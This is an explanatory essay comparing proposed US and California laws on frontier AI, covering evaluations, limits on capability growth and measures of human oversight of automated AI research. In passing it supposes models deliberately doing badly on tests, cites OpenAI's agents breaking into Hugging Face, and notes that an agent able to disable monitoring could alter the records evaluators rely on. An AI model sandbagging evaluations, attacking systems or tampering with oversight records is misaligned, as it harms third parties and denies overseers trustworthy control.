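By early December, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would regulate frontier models without banning superintelligence. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

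| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Trigger | Developing a frontier model; the July version used 10^26 operations | Releasing an advanced model | Deploying a frontier model, inside the company or outside it |
| Tester | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
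| Power to block | Government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt |
| Liability | Trahan published a separate liability bill in October | No special rule reported | Developer liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
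| Status and start | Summary published on 19 November; no start date reported | Introduced on 3 December; no start date reported | Discussion draft; emergency orders almost at once, most other duties after 18 months |

In her revision, Trahan dropped the preemption clause that had divided critics of the July version. ARI had complained that the July bill would override state laws immediately and permanently, while the market of private auditors meant to replace them would take years to develop. It had also objected that developers would still decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. The revised bill leaves state laws in place and lets the government block releases. Hashim and colleagues still consider it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

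Dropping preemption lost the new bill the formal support of Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is due to chair the Commerce Committee once Democrats control the Senate, had also left preemption out of her October framework for AI legislation. Hashim and Irwin quote Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, saying there will be no effective national framework unless Cantwell gets serious about overriding state rules on frontier models.

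Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy had found no sponsor in Congress for a law of this kind. Hashim and colleagues see the act as making official what the Trump administration already does. That is roughly true of the outcome, since the Commerce Department in effect withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June. But the administration's review of new models is officially voluntary, whereas under the act a company would know that it needed permission.

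The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Models would have to meet government standards, and evaluators would test them both before a company used them internally and before it sold them. AI would first speed up AI research through internal use, and the state laws only require companies to describe the risks of that use. In its November outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs also promised safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. Jacobs and Beyer cited the recent incidents as a reason for the bill, and Beyer also cited the "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Maloy said only that companies should show they had done their homework.

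SAFE's liability rule would make it easier to decide who pays after a case like the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack anyone, but that would be no defence under the rule, which covers actions a developer did not intend. It is less clear who would pay if a criminal told a model to attack a bank, because the criminal would have intended the attack even though the developer did not.

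### Who would do the testing?

Trahan and Schiff rely on private auditors, who let a small agency supervise a large industry. But auditors need clients, and a company can hire whichever auditor gives it the least trouble unless the government decides who may audit. Government evaluators don't have that problem, but the agency has to find and keep enough of them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing might be both faster and more independent than a market of private assessors built from scratch. With eight evaluators at each laboratory, SAFE would need 40 people, about as many as the EU's AI Office had working on AI safety in 2026. That seems achievable, although SAFE would compete with the laboratories for the same specialists.

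The Institute also warns that a testing requirement is limited by the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. If five companies each release a model in the same month, an understaffed agency must either delay them all or approve them without close review. Because CAISI's officials have already had to report to a White House office, evaluators inside a company would need protection from both political pressure and the company.

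### How could anyone limit the growth of capabilities?

SAFE is the first of these bills to regulate the speed of AI progress. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

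The wording echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country build AI above a specified level of capability.

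A limit on growth requires a scale. Epoch AI's capability score is one candidate. By that score, OpenAI went from 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, or

(150 − 126) / 29 months ≈ 0.83 points a month

which is about ten points a year. Suppose CAISI made ten points a year the limit. A company improving at twice that rate would use up its allowance in six months and would then have to wait. But a limit for each quarter would be only 2.5 points, and differences of a few points on this score are within the margin of error. CAISI could enforce such a limit over a year or two, but not reliably over a few months.

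Using benchmarks has other problems. A company can measure a capability only after training the model, so it would discover that the model exceeded the limit only after building it. The company could also train a model to do badly on the chosen tests, or the model might do so on its own. CAISI would also have to decide whose progress to measure. If every company could improve only ten points a year from its own best model, the leader would stay ahead for as long as the rule lasted.

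Limits on inputs avoid the first of these problems, because a company can count its chips and operations in advance. But they leave out improvements in method. If training compute grows by a factor g in a year and better methods make each operation e times as useful, effective compute grows by

G = g × e

If CAISI let a company only double its compute in a year and the company became 2.5 times as efficient, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, its effective compute would still grow fivefold. Automated research would mainly raise efficiency (e), which a limit on compute doesn't restrict. CAISI would therefore also need some control over who does the research.

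### Measuring human oversight

A narrower House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, is more specific about what officials would examine. It would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Federal tests before release would have to cover this ability. Evaluators could also ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review, and for the methods used to produce them.

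Tests show whether a model could do research alone, and the internal figures whether the company lets it. The bill from Whitesides, a California Democrat, and his Republican co-sponsor, Pat Harrigan, would use both only for monitoring and sets no limits. Its request for figures applies to companies that have voluntary testing agreements with the government.

To comply with a SAFE rule on oversight, a company would probably have to record at least these things:

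- the share of code changes that go into use without a person having read them
- the share of research computing spent on experiments that no person approved
- how long AI agents work before a person next checks on them
- how much faster research goes with AI than without it

The last figure is the most important and the hardest to obtain. METR could only estimate it for Anthropic, at about twice the historical rate of progress, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI. A company could estimate it more accurately by randomly assigning some projects to teams that work without AI, but one racing its competitors would be very unlikely to volunteer.

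The word "meaningful" in the draft matters a great deal for the other figures. If a company's agents write 20,000 code changes a day and 200 engineers approve them, each engineer has 100 changes to read, with less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour day. Few people would call this oversight, but the company could truthfully report that a person had reviewed every change.

Evaluators inside the company could check such claims. Every experiment needs chips, so they could compare the cluster's records with the list of approved experiments and look for computing that nobody had approved. They could also pick approved changes at random and ask the reviewer to explain them, or insert faulty changes and count how many the reviewers catch. Visiting auditors would find most of this difficult, which is the best argument for SAFE's resident evaluators. But the evaluators would depend on the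 company's own records, which an agent able to disable monitoring might also be able to alter.

### California's temporary moratorium

On 7 December California legislators introduced a package of AI bills. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), it would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight of AI systems, create safety standards and ensure that companies have emergency plans to shut down unsafe AI. SB 1047 already included shutdown provisions, but the moratorium is new. It would stop a way of doing research, whereas SB 1047 restricted the release of dangerous models and SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

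The effect of a moratorium depends on how the law defines self-improving AI. A broad definition would force the largest laboratories to stop everyday work, because they already use AI to write code and run experiments for their next models. If the definition covered only research with no human involved, a company could comply by leaving one person nominally in charge. A workable rule has to fall between the two, which again requires measuring how much of the research AI does.

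A state also has less control over research than over sales. SB 53 has nationwide effects because developers publish a single safety framework for the country. But a company could run its automated research in a Texas data centre and still sell the resulting model in California, unless California also restricted the sale of models developed that way. If it did, opponents would very likely argue, as Andreessen Horowitz did about SB 1047, that California was regulating interstate commerce.

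The package's timing is also a problem, because the new bills will take effect in January 2028 if they follow the same calendar as SB 53. Legislators can make a law effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Eighteen months

Hashim and colleagues think SAFE's greatest weakness is the 18-month wait for most of its duties. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those duties would begin in July 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the limits on automated research would take effect after that research had already been automated. At twice the historical rate of progress, AI would advance about as much in 18 months as it used to in three years.

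The forecast may well be wrong, and the same group badly misjudged the pace only months earlier. The delay also gives CAISI time to write standards and hire evaluators, which it must do before it can enforce anything. But companies could start recording unreviewed work within weeks, even if the limits came later. Those records would give CAISI a baseline for setting the limits.

The emergency power, which takes effect almost at once, only partly fills the gap. The Commerce Secretary can order a halt, but with no evaluators inside the company, the Secretary would often learn of a danger from the company itself. The power would be much more useful if companies also had to report dangerous results immediately.

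The wait will probably be longer than 18 months in any case. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. SAFE is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

### China, and who would control the limits

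Johnson told CNN that Congress should not "smother American innovation", and Trump said that China had no intention of holding AI back. The objection is much stronger against a limit on growth than against the disclosure rules of 2025, because a pacing rule is meant to slow companies down, while publishing a safety framework doesn't require them to slow down.

Lifland and colleagues reply that domestic limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. This is probably partly true, but Chinese developers have made large efficiency gains of their own. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5's capability score eight months after GPT-5 came out. If American companies stopped advancing for much longer than that, China would probably catch up. Lifland and colleagues see domestic rules as a first step towards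 an international agreement, and the case for a long pause depends heavily on getting one.

A limit on growth would also let a few officials decide how fast a company improves, and a president could use that power to reward friendly companies or punish critics. Freezing companies' relative positions would entrench the leaders even more directly than the licences that had worried Anderljung and colleagues. Without a limit, though, a company that automated its research first might gain a lead nobody could challenge. The best protection against both dangers is to apply the same published limits to every company, publish the evaluators' findings and let a court review each decision quickly.

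### Does capability set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the slow pace at which people and organisations change will determine its effects more than its capability will. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and support for the status quo. They want institutional reform, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

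On this view, officials who limit the growth of capabilities are controlling the less important variable. A hospital takes years to reorganise its work around a new model, so there is time to adapt. The argument is convincing for jobs and public services, but weaker for the dangers that prompted these bills. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't depend on any organisation adopting them. Slow adoption can make such attacks more damaging, because defenders, unlike many attackers, have to reorganise.

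Kapoor and his colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This gap is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run a whole research programme, which involves choosing what to investigate. It is not a reason to worry less about hacking, where an attacker knows at once whether the attack worked. Much of AI research is checkable too, since researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error. AI could therefore speed up research considerably while people still choose its direction.

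They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it will lead to superintelligence. That position fits the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act better than SAFE's limits or the Sanders ban. It also fits Bommasani's 2025 advice to California to pass laws that produce evidence.
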